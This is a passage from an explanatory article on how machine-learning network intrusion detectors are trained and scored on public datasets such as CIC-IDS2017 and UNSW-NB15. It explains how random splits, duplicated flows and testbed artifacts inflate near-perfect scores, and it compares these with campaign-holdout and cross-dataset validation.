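# How reliable are near-perfect scores on intrusion detection datasets? External and temporal validation of network attack detectors

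## How detectors are trained, tested and scored

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that inspects network traffic and flags attacks. These range from password guessing to distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines flood a server until ordinary users can no longer reach it. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns of known attacks that people must write and update. Much later research uses machine learning instead. A program receives many examples of traffic, each labeled as an attack or as ordinary ("benign"), and derives a rule for telling the two apart.

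These detectors often score very well on public data. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) reports that TACNet, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2025, reached nearly 100% accuracy on several datasets. Adoption has been slower than such scores would suggest. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a review of 89 public datasets, notes that only a fraction of the teams who monitor real networks relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. The value of a 99% score depends on how researchers turned traffic into examples and which examples they kept back for the test. This section follows a single connection through that process.

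### From packets to a prediction

Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity produced the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset on rented Amazon cloud machines. On 15 February 2018, from 10:59 to 11:40, one of these machines attacked a web server with a tool called Slowloris. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page explains that Slowloris opens a full connection and then sends valid but incomplete requests at regular intervals, so the server keeps waiting for the rest. A server can hold only a limited number of connections open, so enough of these leave no room for real visitors.

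One such connection is a series of packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header with the sender's and the receiver's address. The institute recorded the packets in capture files, and the program CICFlowMeter then grouped them into flows. A flow is a summary of the packets exchanged in one connection. Packets belong to the same flow if they share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, together called the "five-tuple". (A port is a number that tells apart the programs on one machine; the protocol is usually TCP or UDP.) CICFlowMeter treats the direction of the first packet as "forward" and the other as "backward". It normally closes a TCP flow at the packet that ends the connection. UDP has no such packet, so the program closes a UDP flow after a fixed time, for example 600 seconds. Other researchers later found faults in how CICFlowMeter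 builds flows.

Flow records are attractive partly because they leave out the contents of packets. They take far less storage than full captures, and encryption hides the contents of much traffic anyway.

For each flow, CICFlowMeter calculates more than 80 numbers, called features. They include the duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the mean and longest gaps between packets, and counts of the control flags in TCP headers. These numbers, in a fixed order, form the flow's feature vector, *x*. A Slowloris flow should probably stand out for its long duration, small number of bytes and long gaps between packets.

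The flow also needs a label, *y*, which is either 1 for an attack and 0 for benign traffic, or the name of the attack type. Millions of flows are too many to read one by one, so the institute labelled them using its own attack schedule and the flows' addresses, ports and protocol. A flow from the attacking machine to the web server at 11:15 that Thursday, for example, is labelled Slowloris. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) labelled its ToN-IoT data in much the same way, using the ten addresses of its attacking machines and the times of the attacks. Any flow that matches no attack is labelled benign.

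In training, a learning algorithm receives many pairs of *x* and *y* and searches for a function that predicts *y* from *x*. A decision tree, for instance, is a chain of yes-or-no questions about features ("did the flow last more than 60 seconds?"), and a random forest combines the votes of many such trees. In use, the detector receives only *x*. It typically returns a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

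### The public datasets

Traffic from a working network contains private information, and nobody can be sure that all of it is harmless. Most researchers therefore use data from a testbed, a laboratory network on which the dataset's makers generate both the normal traffic and the attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá distinguish three origins of traffic. "Real" traffic comes from people using an operational network for their own purposes. "Emulated" traffic consists of packets that scripts or hired people send over a physical or virtual network in order to record them. "Synthetic" traffic consists of records that a model generates without sending anything over a network. In their count, the normal traffic is purely emulated in 71% of datasets and purely real in 17%. About 60% of all datasets model networks of fewer than 100 machines.

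The table lists the datasets mentioned most often below. Apart from the size of UNSW-NB15, the years and sizes come mainly from Goldschmidt and Chudá, who downloaded and analysed the files themselves. The attack shares come from *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021). A dash means that neither the survey nor the dataset owner's page gives the share.

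| Dataset | Captured | How the traffic was made | Size | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 | 1998 | Emulated US Air Force network | 4.9 million training and 311,000 test records | – |
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | KDD Cup 99 without its redundant records | 126,000 training and 22,500 test records | – |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Commercial traffic generator (IXIA PerfectStorm) | 2,540,044 flows | 12.65% |
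| CIC-IDS2017 | July 2017 | Physical testbed, 25 simulated users | 3.1 million flows | – |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | February–March 2018 | Virtual machines on Amazon's cloud | 16.2 million flows | 16.93% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 2018 or 2019 | Physical testbed, 25 simulated users | 50 million and 20.3 million flows, on two days | – |
| Bot-IoT | 2018 | Virtual "internet of things" devices | 73.4 million flows | 99.99% (in a 5% extract) |
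| ToN-IoT | 2019 | Physical and virtual "internet of things" devices | 22.3 million flows | 96.44% |

The dataset owners' figures mostly agree with these. UNSW gives the same total for UNSW-NB15. For Bot-IoT, UNSW's *BoT-IoT dataset* page lists "more than" 72 million records and an extract of about 3 million, while Sarhan and colleagues counted 3.67 million flows in what is evidently the same extract. The KDD competition task description, reproduced on OpenML, gives about two million connections for the test data, far more than the survey's 311,000. Sources also disagree on the year of CIC-DDoS2019. Goldschmidt and Chudá give 2019, but IEEE DataPort's *DDoS Attack Dataset* (2023) dates both days of recording to 2018.

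The attack shares are less trustworthy than the sizes because they depend on what counts as one flow, and different programs divide the same packets into flows differently. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* page describes three successive conversions of ToN-IoT's published packet captures into NetFlow, a flow format that many routers can export. Attacks make up 96.44% of flows in the original dataset, but 80.4% in the first conversion, 63.99% in the second and 38.98% in the third, even though the attacks on the testbed were the same. The attack share therefore depends on both the dataset and the flow tool, and none of these shares is a good guide to how common attacks are on a working network.

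The two oldest datasets, KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD, are still in use but have nearly disappeared from leading security conferences. The University of New Brunswick, which published NSL-KDD, cautioned that the data may not represent real networks well. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 papers from 2020 to 2023 and found NSL-KDD in three and KDD Cup 99 in one. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in 29% of the papers, though more papers used self-collected data.

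### Random splits and cross-validation

A model that has simply memorised its examples will do perfectly on those examples, so researchers have to test it on others. The usual method is a random split. A program shuffles the flows and assigns, say, 80% of them to a training set and 20% to a test set, without regard to when a flow occurred, which machine sent it or which attack it belonged to. (Many researchers also keep back a third portion for choosing the model's settings. It goes by the name of "validation set", which has little to do with the kinds of validation below.)

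A single random split can give an unusually high or low score by chance. In *k*-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the flows and divide them into *k* equal parts, often five or ten. They train a model on all parts but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. They then report the average of the *k* scores and ideally their spread. This uses every flow for both training and testing, and the spread shows how much the score depends on the split.

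A score from a random split doesn't show how the model handles traffic from outside the shuffled dataset. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists a DoS Hulk attack in which one machine attacked one web server from 10:43 to 11:00 on a Wednesday. A continuous attack like this is called a campaign, and it may produce thousands of similar flows. Even for a campaign of only ten flows, the chance that an 80:20 random split sends all ten to the test set is 0.2 to the power of 10, about one in ten million. In practice, the model trains on part of every sizeable campaign and is then tested on more flows from the same campaigns. The arithmetic behind the split assumes that flows are independent draws, but El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that the flows of a real attack campaign often aren't independent.

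Some datasets come with a fixed split. UNSW-NB15, for example, has a training set of 175,341 records and a test set of 82,332. But Goldschmidt and Chudá found fixed splits in only 23% of datasets, and in 16% of those since 2020. Researchers using the other datasets make their own splits, so two papers that both report 99.5% on CIC-IDS2017 may have tested on different flows.

### What the scores measure

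Suppose a test set holds 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector gives these results:

| | Detector predicts attack | Detector predicts benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Really an attack** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| **Really benign** | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) |

This is a confusion matrix, and all the common scores come out of its four numbers.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
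|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all flows that the detector gets right | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real attacks | 80 / (80 + 45) | 64% |
| Recall | Share of attacks that raise an alarm | 80 / (80 + 20) | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign flows that raise an alarm | 45 / (45 + 855) | 5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |
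| Macro-F1 | Mean of the F1 scores of all classes | (0.71 + 0.96) / 2 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the recalls of all classes | (80% + 95%) / 2 | 87.5% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Agreement between prediction and label, from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance | (80 × 855 − 45 × 20) / √(125 × 100 × 900 × 875) | 0.68 |

Calculating macro-F1 also requires the F1 score for the benign class, which is 0.96 here. The four numbers under the square root in the MCC formula are the row and column totals of the confusion matrix: 125 alarms, 100 attacks, 900 benign flows and 875 flows without an alarm.

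The same detector scores 93.5% or 0.68 depending on the measure, and a third of its alarms are false. The measures differ most when one class is rare. The Bot-IoT extract contains 3,668,045 attack flows and 477 benign ones. A detector that ignored its input and labelled every flow an attack would have an accuracy and precision of 99.99% on it, a recall of 100% and an F1 above 0.999, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. Its failure would be revealed by a balanced accuracy of 50%, a macro-F1 of about 0.50 and an MCC of 0, the value assigned by convention when the formula gives zero divided by zero.

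Macro-F1 also matters when a detector has to identify the type of attack. In the latest NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15, computer worms account for 158 of about 2.4 million flows. Missing all of them would lower a detector's accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, but would lower its macro-F1, averaged over ten classes, by about 0.1.

However, no measure can make up for the wrong test data. A model can have an MCC of 0.99 on a random split and still be useless on other data.

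### Internal, temporal and external validation

Clinical researchers have long dealt with the problem that a model may predict illness well in the hospital that built it but fail in the next town. Their reporting guideline, TRIPOD, therefore distinguishes several kinds of validation, and its terms are easy to apply to network attack detectors.

Internal validation, which includes random splits and cross-validation, tests a model on held-out data from the same dataset as its training data. Temporal validation tests an unchanged model on traffic recorded after all of its training data. External validation tests an unchanged model on traffic from a network whose data was not used to build it. An unchanged model is one that has not been retrained on the new traffic or had its alarm threshold adjusted using the new labels. A test can be both temporal and external.

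It can be hard to tell which kind of test a dataset offers. CIC-DDoS2019 has one day of traffic for training and one for testing, which would be a small temporal validation if the training day came first. The text of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)* page describes the training day as the one with twelve attacks, but the page's timetable lists those attacks under the second day. If the timetable is right, anyone who follows the official split trains on the later traffic and tests on the earlier.

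External validation requires a second dataset with the same features the model was trained on. Sarhan and colleagues found only three features common to UNSW-NB15, Bot-IoT, ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so they extracted the same 12 NetFlow features from each dataset's packet captures. This allowed a model trained on one dataset to run on another. Even with matching features, two datasets may be more alike than they seem. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 come from different testbeds, but the same institute built both, simulated users with the same system and attacked with several of the same tools, including Slowloris and Hulk. If a model trained on one performs well on the other, that shows it can handle a different network but is little evidence that it can detect a different attacker.

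### Three ways for traffic to change

A model can fail on later traffic or traffic from another network because learning algorithms assume that future flows come from the same probability distribution as the training flows. Any departure from this assumption is called a distribution shift, and it can involve a change in any of three quantities.

- **P(x)**, how often each kind of feature vector occurs. A company installs video conferencing, and long flows with a steady stream of packets become common. The model has to judge flows in a region where it had few examples or none.
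- **P(y)**, how common attacks are. This is the base rate. It may be 17% on a testbed and a tiny fraction of that in an ordinary office.
- **P(y|x)**, the probability that a flow with given features is an attack. A burst of short connections to many ports may be an intruder's scan on one network and the security team's own nightly check on another. The features are identical and the right answer differs.

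The third change, in P(y|x), is the most troublesome because P(y|x) is what the model was trained to learn. If it changes, even a model that was perfect on its training network will make errors. A change in P(x) alone does not harm a model that learned the correct rule for all possible flows, but few models have, because the training data cover only some of those flows.

The three shifts are not independent. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so if attacks become rarer but attacks and benign flows each look as they did before, a suspicious-looking flow is less likely to be an attack. Names for the shifts also vary between authors, so it is safer to write out the probability that changes. Goldschmidt and Chudá use "data drift" for a change in the underlying distribution and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between features and labels. They use "label shift" for a flow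 that is benign today and malicious tomorrow, whereas in much of the machine-learning literature the term means a change in P(y).

KDD Cup 99 is an early example of how much the choice of test data matters. Its training records cover seven weeks of traffic, and its test records cover the following two weeks. The University of New Brunswick team drew three random samples of 50,000 training records and trained seven learning algorithms on each, producing 21 classifiers. About 98% of the records in the training file were classified correctly by all 21, compared with only about 86% of those in the test file. The many repeated records in both files distort these percentages, which also don't show which kind of shift was involved. Still, a random split of the training weeks would have shown only the 98% figure.

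A random split tests only whether a model can separate the flows in one dataset, even if the model scores 99%. Temporal validation tests whether it will still work next year, and external validation tests whether it will work on another network.

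## Duplicated and related flows on both sides of the split

A random split puts some flows from every large attack campaign in the training set and others in the test set. How much this helps a detector depends on how similar the campaign's flows are. If they are nearly identical, the detector can score well by recognising flows it saw in training, which may not help it detect future attacks. This is a form of leakage, because the training data contain information that the detector would not have in use and that raises its test score.

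### How one attack produces thousands of similar flows

An attack tool repeats a few steps. A port scanner, for example, tries one port after another to find out which services a machine offers. With fixed settings, it sends the same opening packet to every port, and the target sends the same refusal from every closed port. Researchers usually delete addresses from the features, and often ports too. For a refused attempt, the remaining features describe two packets with fixed sizes and flags, and the short gap between them. If two refused attempts also have the same gap, their flows have identical feature vectors and are exact duplicates.

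More elaborate attacks leave near-duplicate flows. A password guesser repeats the same exchange for each password, but the gaps between packets vary by a few milliseconds, and the sender occasionally has to resend a lost packet. Other flows are less alike but still correlated because they share a cause. For example, when a flood slows a web server, every connection to that server has longer gaps.

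Friji, Olivereau and Sarkiss (2023), in *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection*, counted the attack flows from each source address in CIC-IDS2017. One address, that of the firewall in front of the attackers' machines, accounts for 554,561 of about 556,600. They add that CICFlowMeter sometimes cuts one connection into several flows, which leaves closely related pieces. Benign traffic repeats itself too, since programs follow fixed protocols and send the same requests to the same services. (The next section explains why testbeds make the flows of one class especially alike.)

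### What a twin in training does to the score

Suppose 70% of flows go to training and 30% to testing, and a test flow is one of *k* identical copies in the dataset. Each of the other *k* − 1 copies has a 0.3 chance of also landing in the test set. All of them do with probability 0.3^(*k*−1), so the test flow has at least one copy in training with probability 1 − 0.3^(*k*−1).

| Identical copies in all (*k*) | Chance of a twin in training |
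|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

This assumes each copy is placed independently, which is very nearly true in a large dataset. A pattern that an attack repeats thousands of times is therefore practically certain to appear on both sides of the split.

Let *d* be the share of test flows whose pattern also occurs in training. The overall score is then a weighted average:

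score = *d* × (score on seen patterns) + (1 − *d*) × (score on new patterns)

If 99% of test flows have a twin in training (*d* = 0.99), a detector that gets 99.9% of seen patterns right but only 60% of new ones scores 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.995. A far better detector, which gets 90% of new patterns right, would score 0.998. If only half the test flows had a twin in training, the two detectors would score 0.80 and 0.95.

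The formula is exact for accuracy, and for recall if *d* is the share among attack flows. F1 and MCC can't be split as simply. A high *d* means that the overall score contains almost no information about how well a detector handles new patterns. It doesn't prove that the detector handles them badly.

### How many duplicates the datasets contain

Three teams have counted exact duplicates in large datasets. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues counted them in KDD Cup 99. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), Tolay audited CICIoT2023, a dataset of 33 attacks on a network of 105 "internet of things" devices. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), Zaro cleaned a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers had corrected errors in the flows and labels.

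| Dataset | Usable rows | Rows left | Share removed | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99, training file | 4,898,431 | 1,074,992 | 78.1% | Tavallaee and colleagues |
| KDD Cup 99, test file | 311,027 | 77,289 | 75.2% | Tavallaee and colleagues |
| CICIoT2023 | 46,775,660 | 21,134,351 | 54.8% | Tolay |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 2,099,971 | 1,715,197 | 18.3% | Zaro |

In the KDD training file, 93% of attack records are repeats, compared with 16% of normal records. Removing the repeats cuts the attack share from 80% to 24%. The official test file comes from later weeks, so repeats within each file don't by themselves put identical records in both training and test data. But many researchers drew both their training and test records from the training file, and the arithmetic above applies directly to their splits.

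As a remedy, Tavallaee and colleagues built NSL-KDD by removing the repeated records from KDD Cup 99 and sampling the rest by difficulty, which they measured by how many of their 21 trained classifiers got a record right. They kept all 407 training records that five or fewer classifiers got right, but only 62,557 of the 1,008,297 that all 21 got right. This sampling makes NSL-KDD better for distinguishing good classifiers from mediocre ones, but a score on it doesn't estimate performance on any natural mix of traffic.

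Zaro removed 384,774 rows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, of which 384,746 were exact duplicates and 28 were flows with conflicting labels. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists the classes of the same 2,099,971 rows before any removal, so we can work out which classes the duplicates came from. Port scans, together with a few infiltration flows, lost 223,138 of 230,869 rows, or 97%. The other 161,636 removed rows were benign. Surprisingly, none of the roughly 267,000 denial-of-service flows, distributed or not, had an exact duplicate. Flooding traffic is highly repetitive, but each flow has 82 features, many of them timings, and the timings probably never all match.

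The number of exact duplicates therefore depends heavily on the features, and it is a poor guide to both the number of near-duplicates and the score. After removing the duplicates, Zaro trained four detectors on a random split and set each one's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows raised an alarm. All four detected at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro then trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family and of benign traffic, and tested them on the latest 30%. A random forest still detected 99.5% of attacks, and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, detected 99.8%. A neural network's detection rate fell to 96.2%. This is a mild test, however. For example, CIC-IDS2017 has only one DDoS campaign, so the detectors were trained on its beginning and tested on its end.

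Tolay's results are similar. After removing duplicates and flows with conflicting attack names, Tolay made sure that no feature vector occurred in both training and test data. XGBoost still had an F1 of 0.986. Because 95% of the test flows were attacks, a detector that called every flow an attack would have scored 0.973. But on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, XGBoost scored 0.984, while such a detector would have scored only 0.667. Exact duplicates are therefore not necessary for high scores, but neither study removed near-duplicates.

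### How well a lookup table does

Another way to judge how much a test rewards recognition is to try a method that does little else. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, did this on 12 datasets, some for detecting attacks and others for identifying apps or web services. Their method stores the training flows. For each test flow, it finds the stored flow with the most similar packets and copies that flow's label. It compares only the sizes, directions and time gaps of up to 30 packets, adding up the differences position by position. (For some results, they let all stored flows within a certain distance vote.)

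They also calculated a "maximum achievable accuracy" for each test set. If two flows have identical features but different labels, no model can get both right. The best it can do is to give every group of identical flows the group's most common label:

maximum accuracy = (flows without a conflict + flows with the most common label in each conflicting group) / all flows

Suppose 900 of 1,000 flows have no conflicting labels and the other 100 are identical to each other, with 90 labelled as scans and 10 as benign. The maximum accuracy is then (900 + 90) / 1,000 = 99%.

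| Dataset | Split | Best published accuracy | Nearest stored flow | Maximum achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random | 99.93% | 99.84% | 99.97% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Random | 99.97% | 99.82% | 99.85% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random | 98.85% | 98.31% | 99.17% |
| CESNET-TLS22 | By week | 97.2% | 92.34% | 99.41% |
| CESNET-QUIC22 | By week | 80.87% | 72.91% | 99.57% |

On the three attack datasets, the lookup method comes within about half a percentage point of the best published result. On the CESNET datasets, where training and test data come from different weeks, more sophisticated models are 5 to 8 points better. The CESNET datasets were collected on a working backbone network, and the task is to identify which web service a flow belongs to, not to detect attacks.

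The maximum applies only to the features used to calculate it. The best published accuracy on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of attacks on industrial devices, exceeds this maximum, presumably because that model used other information. Still, a 99.9% result on CIC-IDS2017 is weak evidence for a new method if copying the label of the nearest training flow gives 99.84%.

Jerabek and colleagues also found that the lookup method did better on datasets with more duplicates within their classes (a rank correlation of 0.74 over the tasks). They attribute this to test flows having duplicates in the training data. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't confirm it, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, number of classes and type of split. A more direct test used CIC-DoHBrw, a dataset of encrypted web traffic in which some flows hide malicious activity in address lookups. The lookup method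 was 98.66% accurate with a random split, but only 79.61% accurate when the training and test flows involved different addresses. The maximum achievable accuracy barely changed (98.79% and 98.59%, respectively).

The paper finds that 52.4% of attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 are identical to at least one benign flow, and estimates that a detector's false-positive rate must be at least 9.12%. This estimate is compatible with a maximum accuracy of 99.97% because it assumes that a detector raises an alarm for every pattern that ever occurs in an attack, even if 5,000 benign flows share the pattern with a single attack. A detector that gave each pattern the label most of its flows have would avoid most of those false alarms and miss few attacks.

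### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos made the most direct comparison of random splits with campaign-level holdout, which tests a detector on whole campaigns excluded from training. Campos first reproduced results that Elmrabit and colleagues published in 2020. On a random 70:30 split of CIC-IDS2017, a random forest trained to separate attacks from benign traffic reached an F1 of 0.997, matching the published figure. Ten-fold cross-validation gave 0.999. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest scored 0.983, compared with a published 0.912.

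Campos then trained random forests and XGBoost on all campaigns but one, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each campaign. The datasets don't say which campaign a flow belongs to, so some groups are approximations based on the day of recording. Campos also trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and vice versa. The table gives the model with the best F1 in each test.

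| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random 30% | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | – |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Held-out campaigns | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 0.723 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | Held-out campaigns | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Held-out campaigns | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
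| CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.658 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. On UNSW-NB15, by contrast, balanced accuracy on held-out groups was 99.3% for the random forest and 96.9% for XGBoost.

How well detectors transferred between the two institute datasets varied widely by algorithm. When XGBoost was trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 99.6% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 23.5% of attacks, about a third as many as the random forest did.

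Identifying the type of attack was much harder. On held-out groups of UNSW-NB15, the random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 99.3% to 38.2% when it had to choose among ten classes, and it often misclassified denial-of-service flows as exploits. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 was 0.506. The model identified only 0.5% of the password guessing and none of the infiltration flows, a class into which Campos had merged port scans. Training a separate detector for each attack type raised XGBoost's recall for DDoS on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only half of that detector's alarms were correct.

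### Leakage or novelty?

Campos concludes that leakage largely explains the near-perfect scores in the literature. The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 is consistent with that conclusion, but several other things changed between the two tests.

The 0.997 came from a random forest and the 0.596 from XGBoost. The random forest's best result on held-out campaigns was 0.519, so the fall is larger when the same model is compared. Campos also discarded some benign training flows in the holdout tests but not in the replication, and limited the trees to between 3 and 10 levels instead of using default settings. Tree depth affected the results on the corrected dataset, where XGBoost's F1 ranged from 0.949 with the shallowest trees to 0.863 with the deepest.

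A bigger problem is that holding out a campaign often means holding out a tool. CIC-IDS2017 has five denial-of-service campaigns, each with a different tool. When the Hulk campaign is the test set, the training data contains no near-copies of the test flows, but it also contains no other Hulk traffic. A low score could mean that the detector had relied on near-copies in the random split, which would make its random-split score misleading even for attacks with familiar tools. It could also mean that Hulk traffic looks unlike Slowloris traffic, which would be a limit on how far the detector generalises.

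Two of Campos's results suggest that novelty matters a lot. In UNSW-NB15, every attack type occurs in all four groups, so a held-out group contains no new type, and detection stayed almost perfect. However, the model may have learned to recognise the traffic generator, which a holdout within one testbed can't reveal. In the transfer test, a random forest trained on all of CIC-IDS2017 had a balanced accuracy of 0.787 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which uses many of the same tools on another network. Random forests reached at most 0.680 on held-out campaigns in CIC-IDS2017 itself. Detecting familiar tools on a new network therefore seems to have been no harder than detecting unfamiliar tools on the same network, but the test flows differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

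In Zaro's experiments, the effect of leaving an attack type out of training varied widely by type. All four detectors still caught practically all DDoS flows without having trained on any, probably because other denial-of-service attacks remained in the training data. When password guessing was left out, detection rates ranged from 0% to 57%.

Errors in the dataset also matter. Campos applied the same kind of holdout to the corrected CIC-IDS2017, again with unfamiliar tools, and the best F1 was 0.949. If losing near-copies were enough to lower a detector's score to 0.596, the score should have fallen similarly on the corrected data. But the correction may also have made the test easier. Campos counts three infiltration campaigns in the corrected data and two in the original, so when one port scan was held out for testing, a similar scan may have remained in the training data.

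Friji and colleagues' results on ToN-IoT are ambiguous in the same way, because they replaced a random split with one in which the training and test data had both different attacker addresses and different attack types. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.48, while that of a graph neural network, which also uses the connections between flows, fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Their own graph-based model scored 0.94. XGBoost's score fell because of false alarms. It still caught 99.6% of the attacks, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. Random splits also put related benign flows on both sides, so a detector may look good partly because it was trained on ordinary traffic from the same machines.

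On this evidence, random splits inflate scores, but nobody has measured this effect in isolation. The 40-point fall on CIC-IDS2017 has several combined causes: the loss of near-copies shared by the training and test sets, new tools, faulty data and different training choices.

### Why deleting duplicates is not a neutral fix

Real floods are repetitive too, so a detector that recognises one repeated pattern has done something useful. If it misses a million near-identical requests from an attacker, it has failed badly, but deleting duplicates gives that pattern the same weight as a connection that occurred once.

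In Tavallaee and colleagues' experiments, a support vector machine (a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes) correctly classified only 65% of the original KDD test file, because it misclassified one of the most frequent records. Its score rose on the NSL-KDD test set, where that record occurs once. They regard the second result as the better evaluation, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms. But if the record came from a flood, the 65% score was reasonable evidence that the detector would miss a flood.

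Jerabek and colleagues accept that the same pattern may appear in training and test data if this would also happen in real use. A detector trained on Monday's traffic from a common scanning tool should get credit for recognising the tool on Friday, but not for recognising the second half of a scan whose first half was labelled in its training data. Counting results both per flow and per distinct pattern would show how much the score depends on a few very common patterns.

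### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure leakage alone, researchers would vary only how closely the training attacks are related to the test attacks, and keep the test flows, algorithm, settings, number of training flows and share of attacks fixed. This requires at least two campaigns with the same tool. For example, the test set could be the second half of one Hulk campaign plus a fixed set of benign flows. Three copies of a detector would then train on the same data except for one batch, which would differ between copies but be the same size.

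| Batch that differs | What the detector has seen |
|---|---|
| First half of the same Hulk campaign | The same campaign |
| Flows from another Hulk campaign | The same tool in another campaign |
| Flows from a Slowloris campaign | Only another tool for denial of service |

The drop in score from the same Hulk campaign to another one would measure how much related flows raise the score. The further drop with Slowloris would measure how much an unfamiliar tool lowers it. This experiment isn't possible with CIC-IDS2017 because each of its denial-of-service tools ran in only one campaign.

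For exact duplicates, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) came close to such a design in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*. They studied when to replace a working detector with a retrained one, and found identical feature vectors in both their training and their test data. The repeats made up 13.6% of rows in their CIC-IDS2017 data, 36.4% in UNSW-NB15 and 11.2% in ToN-IoT. They kept every row and label but reassigned the rows so that all copies of a vector were on the same side of the split, with class proportions almost unchanged.

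Then they repeated an experiment on how much a retrained detector gains from 2,000 training flows per class instead of 512. With copies on both sides, balanced accuracy rose by 0.82 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017, 1.66 on UNSW-NB15 and 1.00 on ToN-IoT. With all copies of a flow on the same side, it rose by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38. The two runs used different random draws, so part of the change may be chance. But separating the copies made almost no difference on UNSW-NB15, which had by far the most, so the number of duplicates in a dataset is evidently a poor guide to how much they distort a result. Their method also leaves near-duplicates on both sides. Avoiding those means keeping larger units together, such as whole campaigns or hosts, which has to be decided when the study is designed.

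## Features that reveal the testbed instead of the attack

Keeping a campaign's flows together removes near-copies from the test, but all the campaigns in a dataset still come from the same testbed. The testbed's designers chose which machines would attack, which web page they would request and at what hour. If the simulated users ran on other machines, visited other pages or worked at other hours, attack and benign flows differ in ways that have nothing to do with the attack.

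A learning algorithm cannot distinguish such accidents from traits of the attack itself, because it uses any feature that separates the labels in the training data. Suppose that all the attackers on a testbed use Linux and all the normal users use Windows. The two systems have different default values for one packet header field, so that field alone separates attack flows from normal ones almost perfectly. The field is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to how the attack works. A detector that relies on it will score well on any test set from the same testbed, but on another network it may miss every attack from a Windows machine and raise an alarm for every Linux user.

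### Time-to-live values in the DARPA data

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated traffic in 1998 and 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. KDD Cup 99 is a filtered version of the 1998 traffic. For the 1999 evaluation, the laboratory emulated a small government site and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, as Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*.

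In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had never shown its background traffic to be realistic. The laboratory claimed that the traffic resembled samples from Air Force bases, but the only measure of resemblance it described was word statistics for emails. McHugh warned that the data might contain biases that affected the scores.

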